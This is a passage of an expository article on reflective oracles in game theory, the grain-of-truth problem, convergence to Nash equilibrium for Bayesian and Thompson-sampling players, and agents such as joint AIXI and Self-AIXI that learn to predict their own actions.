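Fallenstein and colleagues present their theorem as a foundation for game theory that does not treat players as special objects. A reflective agent needs only a model of its world, not a list of players, and it treats other agents like everything else in that world. For example, if the second coin in Matching Pennies is glued to the table with heads showing, the first player's program E outputs 1 with probability 1, so the player shows heads. Neither the agent nor the oracle has to classify the coin as a player or as part of the setting. *Embedded Agency* credits reflective oracles with this advance but warns that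 agents based on them have several major limitations.

The agent making the decision still has a special status in the model. To evaluate an action, it needs a version of the world that takes its own output as a variable input. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has this version, and require only that it agree with the real world when the input is the agent's actual action. This condition does not determine what would follow from other actions or which parts of the world count as an embedded agent's own output. In 2014, Fallenstein made the more cautious claim that players need not be special, "at least not to the degree" that classical game theory requires.

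**The choice of equilibrium.** Many games have several Nash equilibria, and game theory often cannot determine which one the players will reach. Reflective agents cannot determine this either. The question "gets outsourced to the oracle", in Fallenstein's words, and the agents play whichever equilibrium the oracle's answers encode.

Suppose two copies make the same query and each earns 1 if their choices agree. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, E also outputs 1 with probability x. E therefore behaves like the truth-teller, and x may be 0, 1/2 or 1. Each copy earns 1 if x is 0 or 1 but averages only 1/2 if x is 1/2, and neither copy's program can prevent this worse result.

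If each copy instead earns 1 when their choices differ, E outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, like the liar, so x must be 1/2. Each copy earns 1/2 on average. The game has two better equilibria, in which one player chooses 0 and the other chooses 1, but the copies cannot reach them because the oracle answers the same query with the same probability for both. If one copy's code has an extra unused line, the two queries differ, and some reflective oracle gives them opposite answers. The outcome can thus depend on code that does not affect what the program computes.

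Garrabrant introduced a refinement called a cooperative oracle in joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. The idea is to choose, from the many reflective oracles, something like a Pareto optimum, where no alternative would be better for one player without being worse for another. This would avoid the coin-tossing oracle for the copies that want to match.

**A common oracle.** The theorem also requires all the agents to use the same oracle. Suppose the two players who want to match have separate reflective oracles. One oracle answers 1 to both players' queries, and the other answers 0. Each oracle is consistent for a world in which everyone uses it. The first player chooses 1 and the second chooses 0, each expecting the other to choose the same action. Both are certain of earning 1, but they earn nothing because their actions differ.

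Meulemans and colleagues point out that agents with different priors can share a single reflective oracle, since the oracle only answers queries and each agent builds its own mixture of hypotheses. The agents still have to agree on which oracle to use, and their evidence does not determine this because any number of other oracles would be equally consistent.

Wyeth and colleagues doubt that this assumption can be justified in general, but they suggest some cases where it may be reasonable. An agent that predicts only itself and its environment can sensibly use one oracle for both. They expect such an agent to learn successfully even if its environment uses no oracle, as long as the environment is in the class that the oracle generates. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might behave as though they shared an oracle.

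The agents' developers did not present them as realistic. Fallenstein gave two reasons for studying them anyway. An idealized model leaves out complications that don't matter for the problem at hand, and it helps show which feature of reality causes each remaining complication. An agent that has unlimited computing power but is still part of its world can help separate the effects of limited computation from the effects of being embedded. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge that reflective oracles don't exist in the real world. They argue that real systems that predict other predictors will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts, such as what a given program will output.

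Nash equilibrium is a doubtful model of real players, as Fallenstein noted in 2014. The equivalence holds when each agent's world model contains the programs the others actually run, but real players usually don't have that information. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a player to follow a Nash equilibrium when the players' policies are private. They give the example of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who has usually chosen rock in similar games. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3, but a player who has noticed the opponent's habit might reasonably choose paper.

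## Bayesian agents whose beliefs include agents like themselves

Reflective agents that have each other's source code can play a Nash equilibrium from the first round, but players without it have to learn about each other from experience. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered an infinitely repeated game whose players start with prior beliefs about each other's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and always play a best response to them. They proved that if each player's prior gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies that the others actually use, the players learn to predict each other and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition on the priors a grain of truth.

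The condition is circular because each player's actual strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, so the other players' beliefs must include best responses to beliefs. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that same class. A single Nash equilibrium is a trivial solution in which each player is already certain of what the others will do, so nobody learns anything.

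Beliefs that look reasonable often fail the condition. Foster and Young give an example in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). Two players play Matching Pennies repeatedly. Each cares only about the current round and believes the other is tossing a coin of unknown bias. After almost any history, a player expects one side to be at least slightly more likely, and so chooses which side to show without randomizing. Each player therefore follows a rule that depends on the history, but neither player's prior includes such rules.

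### The exact condition

Wyeth and colleagues define the grain of truth property for a class of strategies together with a class of games. Take any game in the second class, and give every player but one a strategy from the first. The game and these strategies form the remaining player's environment, μ. That player's beliefs are a mixture ξ over environments. The property has two parts:

- Every event that has positive probability in μ also has positive probability under ξ.
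- Some Bayes-optimal strategy for ξ belongs to the class of strategies.

Both parts must hold for every player, every game and every choice of the other players' strategies.

A stronger version of the property requires ξ to give μ a positive weight w. No event can then be more than 1/w times as likely under μ as under ξ. The weaker version allows small errors. Suppose a player believes that an opponent cooperates in the first round with probability 1/2 and copies the player's moves afterwards, but the true first-round probability is 0.9. The player gives the true strategy no weight, but no event is more than 1.8 times as likely as the player believes, and the player's predictions are correct after the first round.

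### Grim triggers

Kalai and Lehrer give an example of a small class of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Let gₜ be the strategy that cooperates until round t or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class contains gₜ for every t, together with g∞, which defects only after either player has defected.

Each of these strategies defects forever once either player has defected, and the best response from then on is to defect forever too. Best responses can therefore differ only in when they first defect, so each one is some gₜ.

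For example, let γ = 0.9, and suppose a player believes that the opponent is g∞ with probability q and g₁₀ otherwise. Both players have cooperated for eight rounds. Defecting in round 9 has a value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. Cooperating until the opponent defects has a value of 2/3 against g∞. Against g₁₀ it earns 2/3 in round 9, nothing in round 10 and 1/3 in each later round, for a value of about 0.337. Its expected value is above 0.4 when q is more than about 0.19, so the best response is g∞. For smaller q, the best response is g₉.

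The class therefore contains a best response to any prior over the class. If both players' priors give every member positive weight, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies, and the players either cooperate forever or, from some round on, both defect.

Leike points out that adding one strategy, tit-for-tat, is enough to put best responses outside the class. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who has defected may now want to cooperate again, in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat and would return to cooperation. No grim trigger cooperates again after defecting, and neither does tit-for-tat while the opponent is still defecting.

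### Why the class cannot contain everything

The class of all strategies contains every best response, but no prior can give positive weight to every strategy in it. There are uncountably many strategies, and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many, because for each positive integer n, at most n strategies can have a weight of 1/n or more. For any beliefs a player holds, there is an opponent who always takes the action the player considers less likely, so the player's beliefs do not dominate that opponent's strategy.

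The class of estimable strategies is countable, but it leaves out best responses. Suppose the first player in Matching Pennies cares only about the current round and has beliefs that dominate this class. If the first player's best response were estimable, the second player could play against it as in the opposing-sequence argument, and the first player would win each round with probability at most 5/8. But this opponent is deterministic and belongs to the class, so the first player would learn to predict it and eventually win almost every round. This contradiction shows that the best response is not estimable.

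Marcus Hutter listed the grain of truth problem among the open problems of universal artificial intelligence in 2009. According to Leike and colleagues, the only solutions known before reflective oracles were toy examples like the grim triggers.

### A strategy that dominates its own class

A fixed reflective oracle defines a class of strategies, which consists of all those that programs with this oracle can produce. The oracle completes any program's action probabilities into a proper strategy, so listing all the programs also lists the whole class. The class contains a best response to any environment whose probabilities a program with the oracle can estimate. To have a grain of truth, a player therefore needs a belief about each opponent that covers the whole class and that such a program can estimate.

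The obvious candidate is a weighted average. Number the strategies π₁, π₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. Write πₖ(a) for the probability that πₖ gives to a sequence of actions a, given the percepts that came with them. The average gives this sequence the probability

M(a) = Σ wₖ πₖ(a), summed over all k.

If a program can estimate the weights and they add up to one, the mixture M is already in the class. But the weights of a simplicity prior such as 2⁻ᴷ are only lower semicomputable, and they add up to less than one. A program cannot rescale them, because it would have to divide by a total that it can only approximate from below.

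Plain averaging also fails at the next step. The average's probability for the next action α is the ratio M(aα)/M(a). As with Solomonoff's predictions, lower bounds on M(aα) and M(a) do not give a lower bound on their ratio. Wyeth and colleagues note that it is therefore unclear whether any program can produce actions with these probabilities, and without such a program the oracle has nothing to complete.

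Their solution is a program Q that replaces the denominator with a number it can estimate. Write ζ for the strategy that results when the oracle completes Q. After a history h with past actions a, the program works as follows:

1. Q obtains its own text, by Kleene's recursion theorem.
2. For each possible action α, it finds rising lower bounds on M(aα), by including more strategies and improving its bounds on their weights.
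3. It estimates ζ(a), the probability that its own completed version gives to the past actions. It does this by binary search, querying the oracle about Q without running Q.
4. It divides the lower bounds by ζ(a). The denominator is now a number that Q can estimate to any precision, so the ratios have rising lower bounds too.
5. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and assigns parts of that interval to the actions as their lower bounds rise. It outputs the action whose part contains the number, and runs forever if no part ever does.

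Q therefore outputs α with probability M(aα)/ζ(a). The definition is not circular, because ζ(a) depends only on what Q does after shorter histories. The denominator is never zero, because the weighted strategies include one that gives every finite sequence of actions a positive probability.

Completion can only raise the probability of an action, so

ζ(aα) = ζ(a) · ζ(α | h) ≥ ζ(a) · M(aα)/ζ(a) = M(aα) ≥ wₖ πₖ(aα) for every k.

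So ζ dominates every strategy in the class, and it belongs to the class itself because it is the completion of a program. The inequality also ensures that Q's output probabilities never add up to more than one, because the sum of M(aα) over all possible next actions α is M(a), which is at most ζ(a).

Suppose the list contains only an opponent who always cooperates, with weight 1/2, and one who tosses a fair coin, with weight 1/4. In the first round, Q outputs "cooperate" with probability 5/8 and "defect" with probability 1/8, and otherwise runs forever. If the oracle divides the missing 1/4 equally, ζ gives cooperation a probability of 3/4. The average gives two cooperations in a row a probability of 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16. Dividing this by ζ's 3/4 for the first cooperation gives 3/4, so after one cooperation Q outputs "cooperate" again with probability 3/4. However the oracle divides the remaining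 probability in this round, ζ gives two cooperations in a row a probability of at least 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, the same as the average does.

ζ need not be an average of strategies, and completion may change the relative probabilities of different actions, but dominance is all that the argument needs. If a player believes that each opponent follows ζ, a program with the oracle can estimate the resulting environment, and the class contains a best response to it. ζ thus gives a positive share of probability to the best response to ζ.

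### Learning in a known game

Wyeth and colleagues use ζ to meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. They make the following assumptions:

- The players repeat a single game forever, and its payoffs are computable.
- Each player knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's actions after every round.
- Each player believes that every opponent independently follows ζ.
- Each player follows a Bayes-optimal strategy computed with the same reflective oracle.

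Then, for any ε > 0, with probability one, the players' behaviour closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game from some time on. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, each player's expected value is within ε of the best that player could get against the others. The players do not need to know each other's payoffs, because they do not assume that the others are playing well.

In Matching Pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up showing heads at random about half the time. A Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, but that strategy usually lies outside the class, whose members leave exact ties to the oracle. If a player's moves followed a definite pattern within the class, an opponent who believed in ζ would learn the pattern and win.

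The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players reach in games that have several, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Learning in an unknown game

A Bayesian player who does not know the game may never learn to play it well, even with a grain of truth. Leike shows this with a dogmatic prior, which gives high probability to receiving a reward of 0 forever after any departure from a certain routine.

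Suppose that the first player in Matching Pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The first player wins two rounds out of three and the second wins one. Either could win every round, the first by always showing heads and the second by repeating tails, tails, heads. Suppose also that the discount factor γ is 0.9 and that the second player believes, with probability 0.8, that any departure from heads will be punished forever. Following the routine is always worth at least 0.29 and departing from it at most 0.2, so the second player keeps showing heads. As long as it does, nothing it sees contradicts its belief in punishment, because that hypothesis differs from the truth only in what happens after a departure. A similar prior keeps the first player in its own routine. Both players learn to predict what they see, but they never approach an equilibrium.

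A player who knows the payoffs of Matching Pennies could not hold these beliefs. Tossing a fair coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, so such a player would not settle for winning a third of them. The dogmatic prior depends on environments in which the rewards follow other rules.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, avoids the trap. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and follows the optimal policy for that environment. It draws again once the remaining steps carry only a small fraction ε of the total discount weight. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this takes 22 steps. The agent gradually reduces ε, so it follows each draw's policy for longer.

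If the dogmatic player used Thompson sampling, about one draw in five would be an environment without the punishment. The player would then depart from the routine whenever that environment's optimal policy did, and would learn that no punishment followed. A Bayes-optimal player can avoid the same action forever because it compares averages, whereas a Thompson sampler tries it with a probability that depends on its beliefs. As a result, Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected gap between its value and the best possible value tends to zero in every environment of the class.

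The gap is measured from the agent's current situation. If a draw leads the agent into a real trap, the best value it can still achieve is also low, so the gap can close even if the agent never recovers what it lost. Asymptotic optimality therefore does not guarantee that the agent gains more from exploring than it loses.

Wyeth and colleagues study players who use Thompson sampling over all the environments that programs with the oracle can generate. They prove that in any game a program with the oracle can compute, repeated or not, the probability that a player's policy is an ε-best response tends to one for every ε > 0. The players need not know the game or even that other players exist. Leike adds that the players may discount the future differently and draw new environments at different times. With a limit-computable oracle, their policies are limit-computable too.

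The proof is short. The other players' policies are computable with the oracle, so each player's environment belongs to the class. By asymptotic optimality, the expected gap between each player's value and the optimal value tends to zero, and so does the probability that the gap exceeds ε. This is weaker than the guarantee for known games, because each player may still have a gap larger than ε infinitely often, as long as this becomes rarer.

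In Matching Pennies, either player can get a value of 1/2 by tossing a coin, and the two players' values add up to 1. Once both players are within ε of their best responses, each therefore has a value within ε of 1/2, and Leike concludes that they must randomize most of the time. Two Thompson samplers in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may still end up defecting forever, depending on their priors and chance.

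### Corrections to the 2016 paper

Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor worked on both the 2016 and 2025 papers, and the second repairs several claims in the first. In 2016, Leike and colleagues built a mixture over environments and stated that convergence in known repeated games followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. They did not construct the class of strategies or the beliefs about each opponent that the theorem requires. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues supplied both with the program Q and the strategy ζ. The 2016 paper also stated that every player must know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues show that players don't need this knowledge, because ζ covers Bayesian opponents along with all the others in the class.

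Wyeth and colleagues also correct an account of what programs can compute about each other. They no longer describe programs that use the oracle as lower semicomputable with the oracle, and say only that these programs can sample from their distributions. The method that gives rising lower bounds on an ordinary program's output probabilities may fail for a program that uses the oracle, because some of the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

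For Thompson sampling, the 2025 theorem also assumes that the prior's weights can be estimated by a program and add up to one. Simplicity weights add up to less than one, which a footnote in the 2016 paper treated as unimportant. But a Thompson sampler has to draw an actual environment, and with such weights the draw can fail. Completing each weight separately does not obviously help, because the completed weights may not add up to one.

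### Nachbar's theorem

Two theorems had suggested that no rich class could have a grain of truth. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that in many repeated games, players whose beliefs are diverse in a certain sense choose strategies that their opponents were certain they would not use. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalized the result to games in which no player has an action that is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player does better by responding to a known action than by committing to one first. Matching Pennies is such a game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is always better, so the result does not apply and the grim triggers are not a counterexample.

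Wyeth and colleagues present the theorem as a conflict between four conditions on a class of strategies:

| Condition | Requirement | Reflective class |
|---|---|---|
| Learnability | Each player learns to predict the other's actions | holds |
| Caution and symmetry | Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, never lead outside the class | holds |
| Purity | For some fixed ε > 0, every strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart there, whose every action the original takes with probability above ε | fails |
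| Consistency | Each player always has an ε-best response in the class | holds |

Matching Pennies shows why the conditions conflict. For simplicity, suppose that consistency provides an exact best response for the first player:

1. By purity, the class contains a deterministic strategy that takes only actions to which the best response gives positive probability. This strategy is therefore a best response too.
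2. By caution and symmetry, the class also contains an opponent who always shows the other side.
3. Against this opponent, the first player loses every round.
4. By learnability, the first player learns to predict the opponent's moves, and a best response to a correct prediction wins. This contradicts step 3.

Step 1 fails for the reflective class. A counterexample is the strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle whether the t-th program is more likely than not to choose action 1, then chooses the other action if the answer is yes and action 1 if it is no. Every deterministic strategy in the class comes from some program on the list. In that program's round, the counterexample gives zero probability to the action the program chooses, so no deterministic strategy in the class can be its counterpart.

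Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, weakens learnability instead. For play to converge to equilibrium, players need to be able to learn only the optimal strategies in the class rather than every strategy. Norman shows that this weaker condition is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

### Foster and Young's theorem

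Foster and Young place no restriction on what the players believe at the start. Their theorem has four premises:

1. Two players repeat a zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the actions, as in Matching Pennies.
2. Before the first round, a small random amount is added to each payoff. These amounts come independently from a continuous distribution, and each player sees only its own payoffs.
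3. Both players are perfectly rational, with any discount factors below one.
4. Each player forecasts the other's behaviour using only the actions that both have observed.

If the random amounts are small enough, then, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict its opponent if the average squared difference between the probabilities it forecasts and those the opponent actually uses tends to zero. This definition allows occasional bad forecasts.

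The reason is easiest to see for players who care only about the current round, a case James Jordan analysed in 1993. As with perfect predictors, the players cannot both choose a definite side and both forecast correctly. At least one must therefore randomize, and a perfectly rational player randomizes only when both actions have the same expected payoff. Suppose the first player earns 1 for matching on heads and r for matching on tails. That player is indifferent only if the forecast probability of heads is r/(1 + r). There are only countably many histories, so the player makes only countably many forecasts. If r is drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that any of these forecasts equals r/(1 + r) is zero. With probability one, neither player is ever indifferent, so at least one player's forecasts keep failing.

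The proof is harder for patient players, because they may follow complicated conditional plans. Foster and Young show that if both players learned to predict, there would be stretches of any chosen length in which both randomize in every round. They then compare the value to a player of showing heads throughout a long stretch with the value of showing tails throughout. If the stretch is long enough, the difference between these values strictly increases with one combination of the player's payoffs, so at most one value of that combination makes the player indifferent. The probability of drawing that value is again zero.

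The theorem concerns what the players can predict, not the frequencies an observer would measure. Foster and Young note that if each player forecasts the opponent's next move from how often the opponent has made each move in the past, the frequencies of play in Matching Pennies approach the equilibrium. But in almost every round, each player chooses heads or tails with certainty while the other predicts close to even odds.

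Leike, Wyeth and colleagues reply that the reflective class violates the second premise. Its games have payoffs that programs can compute, possibly using the oracle. There are only countably many such payoffs, so a continuous distribution gives them a total probability of zero. Thompson samplers also violate the third premise, because they randomize even when they are not indifferent.

### What the shared oracle supplies

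Giving up purity is natural because Nachbar's theorem implies that, in games like Matching Pennies, any class with the other three properties must lack it, with or without an oracle. Purity requires a deterministic counterpart for every random strategy, and a predictable player does badly in these games.

The reply to Foster and Young depends more on the oracle. Restricting the payoffs to a countable set makes exact ties possible but does not produce them. In the example above, a player with r = 0.8 randomizes only if the forecast is exactly 4/9, and one with r = 0.81 only if it is exactly 81/181. Forecasts learned from frequencies in the ordinary way would approach these values but not stay at them.

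Both papers attribute the exact ties to completion. The players' beliefs include programs that sometimes run forever, and completing them gives the oracle enough influence to make two actions equal in value. The oracle must also be consistent with every program at once, including programs that contain the players' payoffs, so forecasts that depend on it can fit payoffs the forecaster has never seen.

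Foster and Young's random payoffs illustrate this dependence. Almost all of them are uncomputable, but for any particular payoffs, some reflective oracle encodes them in the completions of a looping program. With that oracle, the convergence argument for known games should apply again. But someone would have to choose the oracle after seeing both players' private payoffs, so the players would be using information that the theorem assumes they don't have.

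Both convergence theorems also need the players to share the same oracle, because ζ dominates only the strategies that programs with its own oracle can produce. These include every estimable strategy, so the player can learn to predict opponents who use no oracle. But suppose one player's oracle is limit-computable and the other's stores the halting sequence. The second player can show heads or tails according to whether successive programs halt. This strategy is outside the first player's class, so the first player has no grain of truth about the second, even though both have the same general design.

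Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that Nash equilibria arise naturally only to the extent that it is natural to give the players a common oracle. They leave open how many other solutions to the grain of truth problem exist, and whether reflective oracles are central among them.

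## Whether an agent can learn to predict its own actions

Kalai and Lehrer's players learn to predict their opponents, but each player knows its own strategy from the start. An agent that models itself as part of the world can instead predict its own future actions from experience, the way it predicts everything else.

An agent may accurately predict its own actions and their results but have no evidence about what other actions would bring. Suppose an agent chooses between two corridors every morning and always takes the left one, where it earns a reward of 0.5. After a few hundred mornings, it is nearly certain that it will go left and earn 0.5. This is on-policy prediction, which concerns the histories that the agent's own choices produce, and each new morning tests it. Predicting what the agent would earn in the right corridor is off-policy prediction, which concerns actions that the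 agent does not take. One hypothesis might assign the right corridor a reward of 1, and another a reward of 0. Both give the same probability to everything the agent has seen, so its experience provides no reason to prefer either. Blackwell and Dubins's convergence theorem guarantees only on-policy accuracy.

### A mixture over universes

A universe gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. An agent that is unsure which universe it is in can keep a weighted list of candidates, called a joint mixture. Write h for the history and w(λ | h) for the current weight of universe λ. The joint mixture ρ predicts the next action a, and then the percept e that follows it:

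ρ(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) · λ(a | h)

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a)

Meulemans and colleagues call the first prediction the self-model and the second the environment model. The weights change twice in every step, once when the agent acts and once when the percept arrives:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a)

For example, take two universes with equal weight. In both, the chance of a reward is the same whatever the agent does:

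| | Agent turns left with probability | Reward arrives with probability |
|---|---|---|
| First universe | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Second universe | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If the agent turns left, the first universe's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the predicted probability of a reward becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If the reward arrives, the weight rises again, to about 0.92.

AIXI takes its actions as given and assigns them no probabilities. It has a mixture over environments and changes the weights only when a percept arrives. With the two environments from the table, it would assign probability 0.6 to a reward after either action. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) sums up the difference by noting that AIXI plans its decisions and therefore does not predict them.

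### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to give AIXI a self-model is to run Solomonoff induction on the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It extracts the environment model from Solomonoff's mixture and follows a policy that is Bayes-optimal for that model.

Like AIXI, Joint AIXI plans in a way that is harder to compute than any hypothesis in Solomonoff's mixture. The mixture therefore gives the true universe no weight, and the convergence theorem does not apply.

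This might not matter, because a planner chooses its own actions and needs to predict only its percepts accurately. The percepts may depend on the actions in a simple way even if the actions follow no pattern that the mixture can learn. Wyeth and Hutter examine this possibility in a very simple environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward always equals that choice, so every even bit of the joint sequence copies the bit before it.

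This pattern is simple, but Solomonoff's mixture may not learn it. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved that, for some choices of the odd bits, the mixture's probability for the copied bit does not converge to 1.

The failure comes from programs that stop printing. For any whole number n, we can construct a string z as follows:

1. Start with the empty string, and keep improving the lower bounds on the mixture's probabilities for z0 and z1.
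2. Whenever one of these bounds rises above 2⁻ⁿ, add the other bit to z.
3. Repeat. Each addition leaves behind more than 2⁻ⁿ of probability, so there are fewer than 2ⁿ additions.

Once the additions stop, z0 and z1 together have a probability of at most 2¹⁻ⁿ. But z is far more probable, because a short program can carry out this construction and print z as it grows. The program needs only the number n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits to write. For n = 30, z has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰, up to a constant factor, while its two continuations together have at most 2⁻²⁹. The mixture therefore gives nearly all its probability after z to there being no next bit.

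Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together, with n increasing fast enough to outweigh the effect of the earlier strings, and write every bit twice. Infinitely often, programs that stop after the first copy of a bit make up at least a fixed share of the mixture's weight, so the second copy cannot have a probability close to 1.

In Wyeth and Hutter's setting, the odd bits are the agent's actions. On such a sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's environment model assigns to the rewards so far tends to 0. For example, if the model gives the correct reward a probability of at most 0.9 on 44 occasions, the probability of the whole reward sequence is below 0.01. AIXI's own mixture includes the copying environment, so the probability it assigns to the rewards never falls below that environment's weight in the mixture. Joint AIXI's environment model therefore does not dominate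 AIXI's mixture. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate joint AIXI's environment model either.

They also describe a compromise, which is to extract an environment from each universe and then mix the environments, updating the weights on percepts alone. This mixture dominates both others. However, each extracted environment is a product of ratios, which programs may be unable to approximate from below.

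Normalisation, a simple correction suggested by Solomonoff, helps in some cases. It divides the mixture's probabilities for the next bit by their sum, so that they add up to one. If the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of 0.6 and the wrong bit 0.006, normalisation raises the first to about 0.99. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised predictor learns any computable rule that correctly predicts some of the bits, whatever the other bits are.

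The proof shows that programs that break the rule have a negligible share of the weight in the long run. Another program can recognise the first violation and cut the output off there, so each program that breaks the rule in effect prints a finite string and halts. Along any infinite sequence, as n grows, the weight of the programs that print exactly the first n bits and halt becomes negligible compared with the weight of all programs whose output begins with those bits.

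Wyeth and Hutter conclude that joint AIXI's normalised environment model learns any deterministic environment on its list, whatever actions the agent takes. This result is much weaker than the one for AIXI, which also covers random environments and bounds the total error. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the normalised predictor learns random rules and how fast it learns deterministic ones.

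These negative results assume that an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. The sequence must be uncomputable, but that does not rule this out, because joint AIXI's actions may be uncomputable too. In the copying environment, the best policy is to choose 1 every time. If the agent ever settled on that policy, its history would be computable and the mixture would learn to predict it. The failure would occur only if the agent kept returning to 0, which earns nothing.

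### Convergence with a reflective oracle

A reflective oracle removes the mismatch between the agent and its list of universes. The list now contains every universe that a program with the oracle can generate, and the oracle fills in any missing probabilities. The construction of the dominating mixture policy ζ also works for whole universes. It gives a joint mixture ρ that is on its own list, and programs with the oracle can estimate ρ's predictions.

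The agent's policy is then on the list of policies, because a program with the oracle can estimate the value of each action under ρ and use the oracle to make the final comparison. Wyeth and colleagues prove this for Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions with a mixture over policies. Catt and colleagues assumed that this mixture covered the agent's actual policy but gave no example in which it did. Wyeth notes that the same method works for an agent with a single joint mixture.

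The definition is not circular, because the joint mixture lists every program that uses the oracle, and we can define that list without mentioning the agent. The agent's policy is a program that uses the mixture, so it is already on the list. If a program with the oracle can also generate the environment, then the policy and environment together form a universe with some positive weight w in the mixture.

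This weight limits how badly the agent can predict itself, through the usual bound on a mixture's total penalty. Let μ be the true universe, and number the actions and percepts in order as x₁, x₂ and so on. Dominance means that

ρ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w · μ(x₁…xₙ) for every n.

Both probabilities are products of one-step predictions, so taking logarithms gives

Σ log₂ [μ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / ρ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)] ≤ log₂(1/w), summed over t from 1 to n.

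The left side is the mixture's excess penalty. If the shortest description of the true universe is 100 bits long, its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and this penalty never exceeds 100 bits for actions and percepts combined.

Suppose the agent never faces an exact tie, so its policy is deterministic. Each time the self-model gives the agent's actual action a probability of 1/2 or less, that action adds at least one bit to the sum. Some percepts can make other terms negative, but no step's expected contribution is below zero. The expected number of such actions is therefore at most 100, however long the agent runs. If the agent faces ties, the oracle breaks each one with a fixed probability, and the self-model learns these probabilities too.

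The guarantee does not extend to actions the agent never takes. Suppose the mixture gives a weight of 0.999 to a universe in which the agent always goes left and 0.001 to one in which it tosses a coin to choose between left and right. Predicting what would happen if the agent went right requires discarding the first universe, so the prediction comes entirely from the second, which the agent considers very unlikely.

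Such a prediction exists only if the joint mixture gives every action a positive probability after every history. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a grain of uncertainty, and note that including a completely random universe in the mixture is enough to ensure it. Wyeth considers an agent that reads its own source code and becomes almost certain of its future decisions. The agent never has to divide by zero, because the reflective mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. It is an open problem what the agent would come to predict about actions it has almost ruled out.

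### Joint and separate mixtures

Instead of a joint mixture, an agent could use two separate mixtures, with ζ predicting its actions and a mixture ψ over environments predicting its percepts. Write ψζ for the universe that combines them. Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle, ρ and ψζ give every history the same probability up to a constant factor:

1. A program can use ζ for every action and ψ for every percept, so ψζ is on the joint mixture's list. If its weight there is c, then ρ ≥ c · ψζ.
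2. Programs with the oracle can estimate the joint mixture's predictions. Its self-model is therefore a policy on ζ's list, with some weight u, and its environment model is on ψ's list, with some weight v.
3. Multiplying the two resulting bounds gives ψζ ≥ u · v · ρ.

If c is 2⁻³⁰ and both u and v are 2⁻²⁰, the joint mixture's total penalty on a history of any length exceeds that of the separate mixtures by at most 30 bits and falls below it by at most 40. Wyeth concludes that the choice between joint and separate mixtures amounts to an inductive bias. An agent with separate mixtures can approximately learn that it is part of its world, whereas an agent with a joint mixture can learn that it is not. Their predictions may still differ considerably at a particular step, as in the earlier example, where they were 0.78 and 0.6.

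The argument fails for ordinary Solomonoff induction at the second step, because no program can approximate that mixture's predictions from below. With a reflective oracle, the bounds also imply that a joint predictor learns the copying environment even if an adversary chooses the actions, a property that joint AIXI lacks. By the second step, ζ gives any sequence of actions at least u times the probability that the joint mixture's self-model gives it. Combining this with the first bound and cancelling the self-model's probability shows that, for every sequence of actions, the joint mixture's environment model gives the percepts at least c · u times the probability that ψ gives them.

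### Learning part of a pattern

Kusum proves a more general result about predictors that use a reflective oracle. In the sequence where each even bit copies the bit before it, the odd bits may come from a source that no program with the oracle can generate. The whole sequence is then outside the predictor's list, so the usual convergence theorem does not apply. The copying rule is a partial model because it predicts the even bits but not the odd ones.

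Kusum turns the rule into a complete comparison hypothesis, which predicts each even bit by the rule and gives each odd bit the same probability the predictor does. A program with the oracle can estimate the predictor's probabilities, so this hypothesis is on the predictor's list.

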